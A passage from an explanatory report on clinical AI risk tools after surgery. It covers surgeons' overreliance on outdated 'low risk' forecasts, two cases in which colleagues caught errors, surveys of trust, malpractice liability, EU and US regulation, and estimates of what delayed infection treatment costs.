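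Severe complications occurred in 19.1% of these patients, compared with 28.0% of patients who received standard care. Medical complications fell from 37.3% to 23.7%, and readmissions also fell. If the model caused the whole difference, it prevented about one severe complication for every 11 patients.

The model probably did not cause all of the improvement. The study compared patients before and after the change without assigning them at random, and the hospital introduced the extra care together with the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that the effects of the model and the extra care cannot be separated. Exercise and better nutrition might have helped just as much if surgeons had chosen who received them. The model also predicts death rather than infection, and the published comparison does not show the outcomes of any patients it wrongly placed in a low-risk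 group with lighter care.

A nationwide Danish randomized trial, listed as enrolling patients in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, could settle the first of these questions. Experts estimate each patient's risk without the model in one group and with its help in the other. According to FindATrial's *AI-assisted risk-guided perioperative care for colorectal cancer surgery*, the estimated risk determines the patient's care in both groups. Any difference in complications should therefore come from the model's effect on the estimates. If the researchers also publish results for patients in the low-risk groups, the trial could show whether the model's mistakes do more harm than the experts' mistakes.

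### Two mistakes that colleagues caught

Individual cases can show how overreliance happens, though not how often. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman who arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

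The article doesn't say whether the woman had sepsis, so the alert may well have been right. The danger came from a standard treatment that did not suit her. The charge nurse was deferring to a protocol as much as to the software, and overruling both meant disobeying a senior colleague. The account is Hart's own, and the hospital would not comment on the case beyond saying that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

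In the other case, from orthopaedic surgery, a chatbot gave reasonable answers to questions that left out a crucial fact. Ha and Kelley (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 69-year-old man with cancer, a fracture around his artificial hip and blood clots in both legs. He had bled heavily into his thigh, so after the operation he received only a low, preventive dose of a blood thinner. His surgeons had to decide whether he needed a filter in a large vein to stop clots from reaching his lungs.

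The surgeons asked ChatGPT four general questions, including one about the risk of a clot in the lungs for a patient "already on anticoagulation". The chatbot interpreted this as a full treatment dose and cited low risks. The surgeons decided against a filter and planned to continue the blood thinner at the same dose. The consulting internal medicine team noticed that this dose was too low to treat the clots. Once the bleeding had settled, the patient received the full dose and came to no harm.

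This is like using an old forecast on day four, because in both cases the output addresses a different question from the surgeon's. When Ha and Kelley asked ChatGPT again and specified the preventive dose, its answer gave more weight to the remaining risk. The medical team had also decided against a filter at that stage, but for a different reason. If the consultants had checked only whether they agreed with the surgeons about the filter, they might have missed the dose.

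In both cases the software prompted a decision that somebody else could question. Hart could refuse an order, and the consultants could read a written plan. When a surgeon sees "low risk" and does nothing, colleagues may have no order or plan to challenge.

### Why a missed infection would rarely be reported

The public AI Incident Database lists the Nevada case as *Incident 1374* (2026). The entry relies on one news report and names neither the alert's developer nor the system. It uses the article's date because the event's exact date, "a few years" earlier, is unknown. The case is on record only because a nurse remembered it and told a journalist. The ChatGPT case became known because the surgeons had attached their questions and the answers to the patient's notes, where the consultants could read them.

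A missed postoperative infection is much less likely to leave such a trail. A surgeon who decides to wait might write "observe, repeat bloods tomorrow" without mentioning the software's risk label. A diagnosis on day six is unremarkable, so nobody has an obvious reason to ask what the software displayed on day four. If somebody does ask, the developer can reply that a forecast of low risk did not guarantee the patient had no infection.

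Reports to a regulator have the same weakness, because somebody first has to suspect that the software contributed. A small number of reports is therefore poor evidence of whether the problem is rare or common but hidden.

Hospitals could look for these cases directly. A record system can store which label was on the screen and when the surgeon opened it, and staff could check this whenever they review a late diagnosis. A "low risk" label would not by itself show that the tool caused the delay. In the earlier hypothetical example, about 20 of the 24 patients diagnosed late would have had that label, but deference to the tool delayed only seven or eight of those diagnoses. To separate these from delays that would have happened anyway, the hospital would need to know how often surgeons diagnosed similar patients late before it introduced the tool, or on wards that do not use it.

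## What surgeons say, and who answers for the error

Hospital records rarely show why a surgeon decided to wait, so some researchers have asked surgeons how they use risk tools. For *Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance*, Davidson, Ray and colleagues (2025) held 11 focus groups and interviews with 16 surgeons and four anaesthetists at the University of Florida hospital that developed MySurgeryRisk. Participants discussed a written case, then saw a prototype of the tool with mock patient data.

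### When surgeons say they would use a risk tool

These doctors knew the American College of Surgeons' calculator better than any other tool. They had to type in the data by hand, so they mostly used it for patients they already thought were at high risk. It confirmed their suspicion and gave them a number to show the patient. They often overrode it when it conflicted with their own experience, especially in complex or urgent cases.

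A surgeon who never opens the calculator for an apparently healthy patient can't be falsely reassured by it. MySurgeryRisk takes its data from the record, so it would score these patients without the surgeon entering anything. Participants welcomed this, and Davidson and colleagues expect it to reveal risks that surgeons had not suspected. But some surgeons would also see reassuring scores before they had thought about the patient's risk, and in the experiments described earlier, clinicians deferred to advice most when it came first.

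Participants wanted to know which variables the model used and how it handled missing data. One surgeon asked whether it would still calculate a risk from cholesterol results more than a year old. The invented patient's surgeon needed to ask much the same question about a four-day-old forecast. The feature participants requested most often was a record of predicted and actual complications in their own patients. Such a record would give surgeons feedback they now lack, but figures for the whole department would teach them more because each surgeon sees few missed infections.

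*German surgeons' perspective on the application of artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (Henn, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, on acute abdominal pain. It analysed 263 responses from late 2023, mostly from senior surgeons. Sixty per cent thought AI could help decide which patients were most urgent, but only 46% thought it could predict complications and 45% thought it could make the right diagnosis. Four in five worried about losing their decision-making skills.

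These surgeons seem to regard triage as an organisational task that is safer to hand over to software than diagnosis is. But if software wrongly ranks a patient with an abscess as non-urgent, she waits just as she would after a wrong diagnosis.

### Why stated trust is weak evidence

What people say about trust in general may not match their answers to specific questions. In the survey *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, 94% of ophthalmologists said they trusted human judgement over AI in "paradoxical scenarios". Yet when an AI advised against an operation, 77–79% of participants sided with the AI. When it recommended an operation against the clinician's advice, 91% sided with the clinician.

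Participants apparently trusted whichever adviser was against operating. It is unclear what that implies for a "low risk" label after surgery, because they might accept the label and wait if they prefer to do less, or order the scan if they prefer to avoid danger.

Many surgeons also have little experience to base their answers on. *Ethical considerations for deploying AI in surgery* (Stanton, 2025) reports a poll at a 2024 surgical congress in which 56% of 50 respondents had not used AI in their clinical practice. If asked whether they would follow a tool, they would be guessing how they would behave. Even experienced users may not notice that a label has made them less vigilant.

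*User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer* (Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in Denmark and Norway that recorded decisions as well as opinions. Cancer teams at four hospitals discussed 24 past patients and placed each in one of four risk groups. The 28 clinicians included 19 colorectal surgeons. Half of the discussions included the risk group assigned by the Danish mortality model described earlier.

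The clinicians liked the model but insisted on being free to overrule it. Their praise deserves some caution, because the researchers had developed the model and the interviewer had also trained the clinicians. The patient-by-patient decisions are more informative. Teams chose the same risk group as the model in 41 of 48 discussions when they could not see its answer, and in 36 of 48 when they could.

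That difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the teams deferred, which is consistent with the Florida MySurgeryRisk experiment. However, the surgeons in the simulation had colleagues to argue with, and a surgeon on a ward round may not.

A surgeon's willingness to overrule a tool also helps only when the surgeon disagrees with it. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, cardiologists said they would rely on an AI system if it confirmed their own view. The invented patient's surgeon may already have been inclined to wait, and in that case would not have disagreed with the tool.

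### Blame for following and blame for overruling

A surgeon can have to answer for a late diagnosis after dismissing a correct alarm or accepting a false reassurance. Trainees seem to worry about this more than their seniors. In *Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery*, an Irish survey, 71.1% of surgical trainees reported moderate to extreme concern about liability for AI, while 64.3% of consultants reported slight concern or none. Most respondents in each group thought that several parties should share responsibility for complications.

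There is little evidence on how worries about liability affect care. The review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* found that only 3% of the studies it covered mentioned malpractice. Physicians in Germany expected AI to protect them from liability, for instance by improving their documentation, whereas gastrointestinal physicians in the Netherlands saw legal uncertainty as a major disadvantage.

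In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge a doctor who accepts or rejects AI advice. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient came to harm in every version.

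Participants then imagined that they were deciding a malpractice case. American adults took the part of jurors, who decide such cases in the United States. German physicians took the part of medical experts, whose opinions often settle cases in Germany. They rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision:

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
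| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups thought accepting advice to give the standard dose was more reasonable than rejecting it. American adults rated either dose about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended it, so following the AI gave the doctor some protection even when the treatment was unusual.

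Tacconelli and colleagues found that accepting and rejecting the AI's advice were statistically equivalent when it recommended the non-standard dose. However, their test could rule out only differences of more than about 0.8 points among American adults, which is larger than the 0.7-point gap they treat as important for the standard dose. A modest preference for either choice is still possible.

A surgeon who ignores a correct infection alarm is like the doctor who rejected the standard dose, because both depart from normal care and from the AI's advice. A surgeon who accepts a false reassurance despite worrying signs is more like the doctor who accepted the non-standard dose. American adults and German physicians judged the second doctor more favourably. If real courts did the same, a surgeon afraid of being sued would have a stronger reason to follow alarms than to question a "low risk"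 label.

The comparison is imperfect because choosing a dose is an action, while the surgeon's mistake was to wait. The label also contained no instruction. Jurors might be less forgiving of a surgeon who did nothing when the patient's blood test was plainly abnormal.

### What a reasonable surgeon would have done on day four

To win a malpractice case, a patient generally must prove that the surgeon owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and harmed her as a result. Whether the surgeon fell short depends on what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done in the same circumstances. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), argues that using AI does not remove this duty. A surgeon can be negligent for following advice that a reasonably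 prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong. Few cases involving AI have reached the courts, but judges have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines and diagnostic software.

On day four, a reasonable surgeon would probably have examined the invented patient's abdomen, ordered more blood tests and considered a CT scan. These steps come from a pathway proposed by Noaman and colleagues, which is not an agreed legal standard. Waiting might still have been defensible if the surgeon had examined her, found nothing alarming and arranged to repeat the CRP that evening. Doing nothing because of a forecast made before either sign appeared would be much harder to defend.

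Experts who review the case will know about the abscess, which could make the decision look worse than it was. By the earlier figures, about three in four patients with her label and her two signs would have had no infection. In *Surgery is Thinking*, Cahill, MacAonghusa and Duffourc (2026) warn that reviewing recordings of operations when the outcome is known can create a "liability trap". They point out that the law requires reasonable performance rather than perfection.

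They also argue that relying on AI during an operation has to be reasonable whether or not the decision turns out well. If the same principle applies on the ward, the hypothetical surgeon's reliance on an old forecast would have been just as careless if the patient had recovered without treatment. But nobody would have sued, so court cases would be a poor measure of how often surgeons rely on old forecasts.

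Better tools could raise the standard expected of surgeons. Cahill and colleagues suggest that a mistake that was once reasonable may become unreasonable if AI could have helped prevent it and a reasonable surgeon would have used that AI. If a well-tested tool that updates every day became common, a surgeon who ignored it might find an error harder to defend than a surgeon who never had it.

The patient would also have to prove that the delay harmed her. The hospital could argue that a scan on day four might have missed the problem, as scans sometimes do, or that she would have needed the same drain anyway. So she might not receive compensation even for a clear mistake on day four.

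### What goes into the record

Delayed diagnosis of infections in artificial joints and other surgical sites is a common source of litigation. *When Intuition Meets the Algorithm* (Basile, Bolcato and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which one algorithm combines the patient's symptoms, another recommends tests and a third suggests treatment. If those recommendations were in the patient's record and the surgeon had not acted on them promptly, they could serve as evidence that the surgeon had caused the delay. The authors found no relevant court decisions, so this is their own legal reasoning.

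In the invented case, if the system logged when the surgeon opened the forecast, the patient's lawyer could argue that the surgeon had relied on outdated information. The forecast would also help the defence by showing that the patient's risk of infection had seemed low at the start.

A high forecast may create new duties. Basile and colleagues argue that a surgeon who accepts a documented risk of infection should also document what was done about it, such as closer follow-up or different arrangements for dressing the wound. A low forecast creates no such tasks, which saves work when the forecast is right but leaves patients with less protection when it is wrong.

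They also recommend that surgeons record their reasons for departing from AI advice. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* similarly expects that surgeons will increasingly have to justify such departures. This could encourage overreliance, because a busy surgeon can avoid the explanation by accepting the output. A hospital could reduce that incentive by asking for one line of reasoning whenever a forecast influences a decision, whether or not the surgeon follows the forecast.

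### What the hospital and the maker might owe

Hashimoto and colleagues divide the risks of surgical AI into those that come from the system, the clinician who uses it and the institution that deploys it. More than one of these can contribute to the same injury. The surgeon's mistake on day four would not rule out a claim against the hospital or the company that made the tool.

The hospital would have to show that it had chosen a suitable tool, checked it on its own patients and kept monitoring it. The patient would have a stronger case if the hospital had installed a model from another hospital without testing its calibration, or had used it for emergency patients, for whom it was known to perform badly. Her case might also be stronger if nobody had told the surgeons that the forecast never changed after the operation.

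The manufacturer could be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or failure to warn users about a limitation. An obvious basis for a claim would be a display that showed "low risk" on day four without the date of the forecast. The company would have a much better defence if the screen and the training materials clearly stated when the forecast was made. Its contract with the hospital might also determine which of them paid.

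Proving that the forecast itself was defective would be harder. Her lawyers would need to show that similar patients became infected much more often than the model predicted, and only the hospital and the company are likely to have those data. If the hospital had never checked the tool's accuracy, that failure might be easier to prove than the inaccuracy itself.

To prevent such failures, Hashimoto and colleagues recommend regular audits, a senior officer responsible for clinical AI, and built-in limits on which patients a tool can be used for. These measures address identifiable faults, such as an unnoticed decline in a model's accuracy. They also suggest certifying surgeons on each tool's known weaknesses. This would at least ensure that surgeons knew how old a forecast was, but the Pakistani trial described earlier suggests that training alone may not stop them from relying on it.

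### Whom the public blames

Surgeons generally accept that they are responsible for what happens to their patients. Duffourc and colleagues heard this from 18 European and American surgeons in six focus groups, as described by Leivaditis and colleagues. The surgeons were also uncertain about when a manufacturer would be liable. Khullar and colleagues found that the American public and physicians most often held the clinician responsible for an error involving AI.

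People may blame the hospital more when AI is involved. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two studies. In the first, people held the hospital more responsible for harm to a patient, and were more likely to pursue legal action, if AI had been involved than if only a human doctor had.

The second study compared three ways for a doctor and an AI to work together. The AI either did most of the work with limited oversight, produced an answer for the doctor to review, or contributed to an assessment that the doctor was also making independently. People held the hospital significantly less responsible, and said they were less likely to complain, when the doctor made an independent assessment.

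A hospital could be especially exposed to blame if it used software to screen wound photographs. If the software screened out responses, as in the simulation by McLean and colleagues, a patient whose infection it missed would learn that no clinician had looked at her photograph. The hospital could not call that close collaboration, however carefully staff had reviewed the other photographs.

The researchers suggest that hospitals present AI as part of a collaborative clinical process. This is good advice only if the process really is collaborative. A doctor who glances at a label and clicks "confirm" may look closely involved without making the patient any safer.

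### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. Its article on human oversight requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Lawmakers have postponed this requirement for medical devices.

Awareness is a modest goal, since clinicians who know about automation bias can still be influenced by a particular label. Basile and colleagues also criticise the Act for having no way to respond when a system's risk changes as it takes in new patient data. They note that an Italian law of September 2025 goes further on how people use AI. It requires training for professionals who have to use these systems, and makes senior managers responsible if failure to provide it leads to harm. The law also requires doctors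 to tell patients when they use AI, and doctors remain responsible for their own decisions.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support as a medical device. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a framework the agency proposed in 2019. Under that framework, the level of scrutiny depends on how strongly the software's output affects a decision and how serious the patient's condition is. A company can also submit a plan for future changes, such as retraining a model, and make them without a new application each time. That could make it easier to update an infection model with data from each hospital's own patients.

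American law exempts some decision support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on them. But clinicians may not review a recommendation, and a review may not reveal a mistake. The physicians who used CORA could check its sources, and some still changed correct answers to wrong ones.

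## Studies of delay, length of stay and cost

If the woman with the abscess went to court, her lawyers would have to say what the two-day delay had cost her. The widely used estimate that an SSI adds about ten hospital days and $20,000 does not measure this, because it compares infected patients with uninfected ones, and she would have had the abscess even if her surgeon had ordered a scan on day four. The delay cost her the difference between early and late treatment, which is probably much less. The cost of delays caused by software is lower still, because surgeons would diagnose some infections late even without it.

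### An old figure still in use

Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) say that an SSI extends the average stay by 9.7 days and costs about $20,000. Those numbers come from *Surgical site infection* (2009), which used American hospital records from 2005. The study identified SSIs by a single billing code and found them in 6,891 of 723,490 surgical stays. The average extra cost was $20,842, in the prices of the time.

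These averages describe infections recorded during a hospital stay for surgery. The study estimated that such infections added 406,730 hospital days nationally, which at 9.7 days each implies about 42,000 infections. It also counted 91,613 readmissions to treat an SSI, which averaged 5.7 days and roughly $7,600 each. The usual figure therefore leaves out readmissions, which were more common and cheaper per case.

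### Newer estimates by infection and country

*A Systematic Review of Length of Stay Linked to Hospital-Acquired Falls* (Hasan, Bechenati and colleagues, 2025) found that surgical site infections (SSIs) in the United States added a mean of 8.1 days to hospital stays across 32 studies. The mean was 10.3 days in studies published before 2014 and 7.2 in later ones. The difference by infection depth was much larger, with superficial infections adding 1.0 day and deep ones 14.0.

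Ai, Jung and colleagues (2025) give a higher American estimate in *Clinical outcomes and hospital-reported cost associated with surgical site infections*. They work for Becton Dickinson, a medical technology company. The hospitals they studied reported only 0.15 SSIs per 100 admissions, perhaps because the hospitals reported mainly the serious infections.

Three European studies give separate figures for different operations or infections. *Clinical and economic burden of surgical site infections following selected surgeries* (Foux, Szwarcensztein and colleagues, 2025) used France's national hospital database. Some of the researchers work for Johnson & Johnson, which sells surgical products. *Impact of healthcare-associated infection on length of stay* (Stewart, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) followed all adult inpatients at two Scottish hospitals, including those who had no surgery. *The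 economic impact of anastomotic leak after colorectal cancer surgery* modelled the cost of bowel leaks in Spain from published studies and expert opinion.

| Country and infection | Extra days | Extra cost | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, SSI | 11.6 | $30,689 | Ai and colleagues |
| France, SSI after digestive surgery | 13 | €5,246 | Foux and colleagues |
| France, SSI after gynaecological or obstetric surgery | 7 | €5,363 | Foux and colleagues |
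| France, SSI after heart surgery | 15 | €5,725 | Foux and colleagues |
| France, SSI after hip or knee surgery | 20 | €11,097 | Foux and colleagues |
| Scotland, SSI | 9.8 | not given | Stewart and colleagues |
| Scotland, pneumonia | 16.3 | not given | Stewart and colleagues |
| Scotland, bloodstream infection | 11.4 | not given | Stewart and colleagues |
| Scotland, urinary infection | none | not given | Stewart and colleagues |
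| Spain, leak after colon cancer surgery | not given | €38,819 | *The economic impact of anastomotic leak* |
| Spain, leak after rectal cancer surgery | not given | €32,599 | *The economic impact of anastomotic leak* |

Estimates of extra hospital days transfer between countries better than estimates of extra cost. In *An evaluation study of direct economic losses from surgical site infections*, infected patients stayed 11 days longer than matched patients without an infection, similar to the American study, but the extra cost was only $1,364, compared with about $4,800 for a whole stay without infection. Cost estimates for bowel leaks vary even more. *The economic impact of anastomotic leakage after colorectal surgery*, a review, found extra costs from €2,250 in Romania to €83,633 in Brazil, adjusted for inflation and purchasing power. Part of that gap arises because the Brazilian figure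 includes the 30 days after the stay and the Romanian one does not.

### Why the extra days are usually overstated

Scottish patients who caught an infection in hospital stayed a median of 30 days, while the others stayed 3. Some of the 27-day difference arises because sicker patients stay longer anyway and are more likely to become infected.

A long stay gives a patient more time to catch an infection. Half of the Scottish infections appeared nine or more days after admission, so patients discharged before then could not be among them. The infected group therefore consists largely of patients who would have had long stays anyway. Simply comparing their total stays with those of uninfected patients also counts the days before the infection began as part of its effect, an error statisticians call time-dependent bias.

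Stewart and colleagues accounted for the timing of infection with a multi-state model, in which each patient moves from "admitted" to "infected", "discharged" or "dead". For each day after admission, the model compares patients who already have an infection with those still in hospital without one, and estimates each group's remaining stay. It then averages the differences, giving most weight to the days on which infections usually began. The estimate was 7.8 extra days, less than a third of the 27 from the simple comparison. This may still be too high, because accounting for timing does not remove differences in how ill the two groups were.

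Most published estimates of excess length of stay ignore when the infection began. Manoukian, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating excess length of stay due to healthcare-associated infections*, reviewed 92 studies and found that about three-quarters treated the infection as if it had been present on admission. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that many studies in their own review have this flaw. Their average of 8.1 days is therefore probably too high, and adding more studies of the same kind would not correct it.

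The French estimates also look too high. Foux and colleagues matched infected and uninfected patients on age, sex and other illnesses, but not on when the infection began or on the exact operation. Their digestive group includes both bowel resections and appendix removals, so a patient infected after a bowel resection could be matched with someone who went home two days after having an appendix out. The researchers did account for the timing of infection when they studied deaths, and found that an SSI after digestive surgery roughly doubled the rate of death in hospital.

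Other complications inflate cost estimates too. In *The impact of surgical site infection*, median hospital costs were €16,685 with an SSI and €11,235 without, a gap of €5,450. The gap fell to about €2,550 when the researchers excluded patients with severe complications. That exclusion probably removes some of the cost of the infections themselves, because an abscess that needs a drain counts as a severe complication on the scale they used. The true figure is likely between €2,550 and €5,450.

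### What late treatment adds

A two-day delay could add anywhere from no hospital days to weeks. If the infection is mild and the patient is already at home, a doctor may simply open the wound on Thursday instead of Tuesday. *Dual Surveillance of Surgical Site Infections Using CDC and ASEPSIS Criteria*, a study of bowel surgery, found that patients whose SSI appeared after discharge had stayed a median of 10 days, the same as patients with no infection. Their infections led to more clinic visits, a median of six compared with one.

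A two-day delay adds about two days to a patient's stay if she is still in hospital and the delay only postpones her recovery. It adds far more if the infection spreads in the meantime and she needs an operation rather than a drain.

The effect of delay is difficult to measure directly because surgeons act fastest on the patients who look sickest. A study comparing early with late treatment could find more deaths among patients treated early, even if every hour of delay did harm. Researchers would need to compare patients who were equally ill when the first signs appeared. Marres and colleagues' study of missed leaks partly avoids this problem, because the delay followed a misleading scan rather than a surgeon's judgement that the patient could wait. However, the study was too small to show how a day's delay affects survival or cost.

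Severe infections cost much more to treat than mild ones. In *Environmental and financial cost of surgical-site infection by severity*, the mean cost of an infection after leg artery surgery was €392 if it was mild, €9,754 if moderate and €37,036 if severe. In the Spanish model, treating a leak after colon surgery costs about €13,800 without another operation, and about €45,000 if surgeons have to operate again and create a stoma (an opening that diverts the bowel through the skin).

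A delay that turned the less expensive kind of leak into the more expensive kind would therefore add about €31,000. The average cost of a delay must be well below that, because many leaks are severe from the start and many mild infections stay mild for two more days, though these studies cannot show how far below.

### High-risk patients sent to an ordinary ward

Undertriage can also delay treatment. Staff on an ordinary ward typically assess each patient every four hours, so a complication has longer to develop before anyone notices. *Association of Postoperative Undertriage to Hospital Wards With Mortality and Morbidity* (Loftus, Ruppert and colleagues, 2021) looked for such delays in past admissions at the University of Florida hospital that developed MySurgeryRisk.

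The researchers used a machine-learning model to estimate each patient's risk at the end of surgery. They classed a ward patient as undertriaged if the predicted risk of death, or of at least 48 hours in intensive care, was in the top quarter for all inpatient surgery. Of 12,348 ward patients, 1,306 were undertriaged. The researchers compared them with 2,452 patients who had similar predicted risks but went to intensive care. They left out intensive care patients who needed a ventilator or drugs to support their blood pressure within two hours of surgery. The paper gives a total of 14,890 admissions, although its groups add up to 14,800.

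| | Undertriaged to a ward | Intensive care, similar predicted risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median hospital stay | 8.1 days | 6.0 days |
| Died in hospital | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Discharged to a hospice | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Unplanned breathing tube | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Acute kidney injury | 26.1% | 19.5% |
| Second operation | 27.6% | 14.4% |
| Median hospital cost | $26,900 | $32,700 |

The matching makes it unlikely that the ward patients did worse simply because the model rated them as higher risk. It can't rule out that they were sicker in ways the score did not capture, and there are signs that they were. Two-thirds of them had come in as emergencies, compared with about a third of the intensive care group.

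The score may have made the comparison unfair. One of the model's five most important inputs was where staff had planned to send the patient after surgery. Staff had booked 64% of the comparison group into full intensive care, but only 7% of the undertriaged group. If an intensive care booking raises the predicted risk, as seems likely, a ward patient would need more signs of illness elsewhere in the record to reach the same score. The two groups would then differ in health even though their scores matched.

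Orders not to resuscitate are a less convincing explanation. More of the undertriaged patients had such an order before surgery (4.1% versus 1.1%), and patients with one might receive less aggressive treatment. But the gap is almost the same when these patients are excluded, with 3.1% of the undertriaged patients dying or going to a hospice, compared with 1.2% of the others.

The difference in deaths is based on only 36 deaths in total. The study also did not measure infections or how long anyone waited for treatment, so the two extra days do not measure the effect of a late diagnosis. The study does give some reason to worry about a tool that wrongly labels patients "low risk" at the end of surgery, since the label could send them to the ward, where these patients fared worse.

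### What a tool's mistakes might cost

None of these studies estimates the cost of delay caused by software, but the earlier example of 1,000 operations allows a rough calculation. In that example, the surgeon using the tool treated 23.75 infections late, 7.5 of them because of false reassurance. Correct flags prevented 13.75 other delays, so the tool led to 6.25 fewer delays overall.

Ai and colleagues' figures imply that a hospital day costs roughly $2,600. A low assumption is that each late treatment adds two days to the stay, the length of the invented patient's delay. A higher assumption is five days, which is about right if the delay also turns a quarter of superficial infections into deep ones, each of which adds 13 days.

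| Per 1,000 operations | Patients | Two days per delay | Five days per delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Having an infection | 100 | $3,070,000 | $3,070,000 |
| Late treatment, whatever the cause | 23.75 | $123,500 | $308,750 |
| Late treatment caused by the tool | 7.5 | $39,000 | $97,500 |

The cost attributable to the tool is the cost of the extra delay it causes. Multiplying the 25 infections it misses by the full cost of an SSI gives $767,000, which is 8 to 20 times too high because it includes the cost of the infections themselves and of delays that would have happened without the tool.

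To find out whether the tool saves money overall, we also need the cost of its 225 false alarms:

net cost = 225 × *f* − 6.25 × *d* × $2,600

Here *f* is the average cost of a false alarm and *d* is the number of extra days per late treatment. The test and drug prices below are assumed round numbers. In the low-cost case, every falsely flagged patient gets only a blood test and an examination. In the high-cost case, one in ten also has a CT scan and a course of antibiotics, and one in five stays an extra night.

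| Per 1,000 operations | Low-cost case | High-cost case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra days per late treatment | 5 | 2 |
| Saved by treating 6.25 more infections promptly | $81,250 | $32,500 |
| Blood tests and examinations ($50 each) | $11,250 | $11,250 |
| CT scans ($500 each) | none | $11,250 |
| Antibiotics ($100 a course) | none | $2,250 |
| Extra nights | none | $117,000 |
| Net result | saves $70,000 | costs $109,250 |

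Whether the tool saves or loses money depends on how many extra nights falsely flagged patients stay. If one in five of them stayed another night in the low-cost case, the tool would lose $47,000 instead of saving $70,000. If none of them stayed longer in the high-cost case, it would save about $8,000. An uneventful night for a healthy patient probably costs less than $2,600, but even at $1,000 a night the tool would lose about $37,000 in the high-cost case. A hospital that wants to know whether its tool saves money should first check how long falsely flagged patients stay.

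This comparison assumes that correct flags help more patients than false reassurance harms. The tool would then prevent more delays than it causes, so it looks better when each delay costs more. If surgeons gained nothing from correct flags, as in the mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, the tool would lose money in both cases, regardless of what happened to the extra nights.

The calculation also leaves out the saving from sending low-risk patients home sooner, which may interest hospitals most. If one in ten of the 700 unflagged patients left a night early, the hospital would save 70 nights, or $182,000, more than enough to cover the loss in the high-cost case. Two or three of those 70 patients would have infections that were discovered only at home, but the hospital's accounts would still show a saving.

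### Who pays

France's public insurer pays hospitals a lump sum for each stay, which covers most drugs and treatments. Foux and colleagues calculated costs from the insurer's side, so their figure of €5,246 for 13 extra days after digestive surgery, about €400 a day, is what the insurer pays, not what the hospital spends. The hospital bears any cost above that. British hospitals may lose money in the same way. One British study in the review of bowel leaks estimated the economic burden of a leak at roughly double the hospital's payment.

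A lump sum gives the hospital a reason to avoid long stays, but less reason to worry about infections that appear after discharge, because the insurer pays for a second stay if the patient comes back. When a false alarm keeps a patient for an unnecessary extra night, the hospital pays for it out of the original sum. A hospital that adjusted its tool to suit its own budget might therefore choose a threshold that flags too few patients.

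American hospitals also face federal penalties if their rates of certain complications, including SSIs, are above the national average. These penalties encourage hospitals to prevent infections but do little to speed up treatment, because infection counts don't measure delay.

In the Florida study, the undertriaged patients stayed in the hospital longer and died more often, yet the median cost of their care was $5,800 lower, presumably because intensive care is expensive. An evaluation based only on hospital costs would count their placement on the ward as a saving.

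Elevance Health's *The Burden of Health Care Utilization, Cost, and Mortality* (2024), a summary of research by an American insurer, links SSIs after heart, weight-loss and orthopaedic surgery to higher out-of-pocket costs for patients. The $39,000 to $97,500 estimated above for delays caused by the tool excludes patients' pain, lost earnings and risk of death.
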